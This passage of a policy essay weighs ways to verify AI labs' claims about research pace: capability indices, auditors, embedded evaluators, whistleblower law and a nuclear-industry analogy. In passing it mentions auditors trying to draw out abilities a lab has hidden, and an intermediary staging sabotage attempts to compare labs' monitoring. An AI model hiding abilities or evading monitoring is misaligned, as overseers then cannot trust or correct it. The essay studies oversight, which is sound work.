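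Outsiders can already check the capability scores of released models. Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.67 on its public index, almost identical to Anthropic's 142.5. It gives o3 147.06, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5, so Anthropic's figure of 149 is slightly high. Anthropic uses its own version of the index, which could easily explain such a small difference. This is good evidence that Anthropic measured its competitor's older models fairly, but outsiders can't run the same check on its November model.

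A common test also can't establish that a lab has submitted its best model. For that, someone has to look at the lab's records.

### Auditors

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, has argued for auditing labs the way accountants audit companies. A financial auditor compares a sample of a company's invoices with its accounts, checks that the company has applied the accounting rules consistently, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. Investors can then rely on the accounts without seeing the records behind them.

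An auditor could do much the same for a lab's progress report. The lab would hand over a list of every model above a certain size that it had trained, and the auditor would compare the list with records of the lab's chip use. The auditor would also rerun some of the tests and check that the definitions matched last year's. Competitors would receive the figures and the auditor's opinion, but not the training methods.

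Finding a hidden model this way would be hard, because a frontier model no longer needs a huge training run. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip, 100,000 chips could do that many in about a month. A lab with a million such chips would need only about 3% of its quarterly chip time for the run, so an auditor would have to account for nearly everything the chips did.

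Auditors of AI labs also lack an equivalent of accounting standards. They could confirm that a lab had calculated its index correctly, but two competent auditors could still disagree about how much of the improvement came from AI, as researchers did about Anthropic. Larsen and colleagues think that to detect gaming, auditors would need to read the lab's training algorithms and datasets and try to draw out abilities the lab had hidden. Few people have the skills for this, and many of them work for a competitor or might soon.

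A lab that chose and paid its own auditor could create a conflict of interest already seen in accounting. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after years of misleading accounts that Andersen had approved. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit and creating a board to inspect auditors. No such board yet exists for AI.

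### Evaluators inside the lab

In an autumn 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that labs admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. An auditor typically asks for records after the event, whereas an embedded evaluator could follow research as it happened. An evaluator who sat in on a planning meeting, for example, might hear about a model missing from the auditor's list.

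Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other labs and has begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for similar steps across the industry, and 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has made the same commitment. In Kaplan's plan, the evaluators would test unreleased models, which are the most likely to speed up a lab's research.

During 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR's staff could form their own view of the company's pace. But Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public saw, so competitors had to take most of METR's reasoning on trust.

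METR had limited access for its *Frontier Risk Report*, a study of loss-of-control risk, and had to justify every question it asked the labs. The few staff who could see all the answers could compare competing labs' private information, which no lab could do for itself. These restrictions made the labs willing to answer, but they also meant that very few people could spot a mistake.

Employee-like access has its own weaknesses. Evaluators who spend months with a research team may come to share its assumptions, and a lab that admits them voluntarily can ask them to leave. They may also unintentionally carry ideas from one lab to the next. A lab could require separate evaluators for each company, but then nobody could compare the companies.

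Evaluators could avoid some of the disputes over redaction by agreeing in advance on the exact statements they would pass on. An evaluator might confirm, for example, that a lab's figure included every model in internal deployment and that its definitions had not changed since the last report. Competitors could then rely more on the figure without learning anything about the lab's methods.

### Employees who know the figure is wrong

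A lab can hide a model from an auditor more easily than from its own staff. Suppose 50 employees know that their company left a model out of its report, and each has a 2% chance of telling someone in authority within a year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one will is 64%. If only five people know, the chance falls to 10%, so a lab that wanted to deceive its rivals would tell as few people as possible. But it is hard to use a powerful model for research while hiding it from most of the researchers.

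Employees are more likely to report false figures if the law protects them, but current law covers such reports poorly. California's SB 53 forbids labs from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. This protection applies only to staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who knew that a lab had understated its pace of research to a competitor might not meet either condition.

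An employee who reveals that a company misled its competitors in a voluntary exchange may not be reporting a breach of the law. If a statute required companies to report the figures, a false figure would break the law, and California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report violations to the government. Staff at a listed company such as Anthropic can also go to the SEC if they think it has misled investors.

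None of these laws would clearly protect someone who told a competitor directly. Federal law protects people who confidentially give trade secrets to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation, but not people who give them to a rival firm. Labs have also used contracts to discourage criticism. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that could take away shares they had already earned if they disparaged the company. A warning from inside a lab is therefore more likely to reach rivals through a government body.

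### What nuclear operators tell one another

The companies that run America's nuclear plants have shared candid information through an intermediary since 1979. That March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, and operators there had made a similar mistake without serious damage, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

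The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every company that operates a US commercial reactor belongs to it. Operators send it reports of equipment failures and mistakes, which it analyses and circulates to the others. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experts from other companies also visits each plant, watches people at work and gives the plant a score from 1 (best) to 5.

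INPO does not publish the scores, so staff can speak fairly freely. But chief executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare, and few want to rank last in front of their peers. The scores also affect what companies pay for insurance. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that competitors submitted to this because, after Three Mile Island, each believed that one more serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them.

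That pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a harsh assessment to the company's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees argues that INPO's influence depended on a regulator that could step in when persuasion failed.

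An INPO for AI labs could use many of the same methods. Labs also have reason to fear one another's accidents, since a disaster at one might bring strict rules for all. Visiting teams could include researchers from other labs, who know where problems are often missed. The intermediary could stage the same sabotage attempts at each lab and privately tell each member how its monitoring compared with the others'.

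The comparison with utilities fails when the figures measure research speed. In 1979 most American utilities had a monopoly in their own region, so a plant that copied another's safety routine took no customers from it. AI labs compete for the same customers and staff, and each wants the routines that make its rivals' research faster. Learning that a plant has the worst safety score gives its manager a reason to improve safety, which benefits everyone, but learning that it has the slowest research gives a lab a reason to speed up.

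INPO also judges plants whose designs change little over decades, and it can count unplanned shutdowns without much argument about what they mean. The labs' intermediary would have to compare research programmes that change every few months, using measures the labs still dispute. And when INPO began its work, the NRC already had the power to close a plant, whereas no American regulator has comparable standing authority over the pace of research inside an AI lab.
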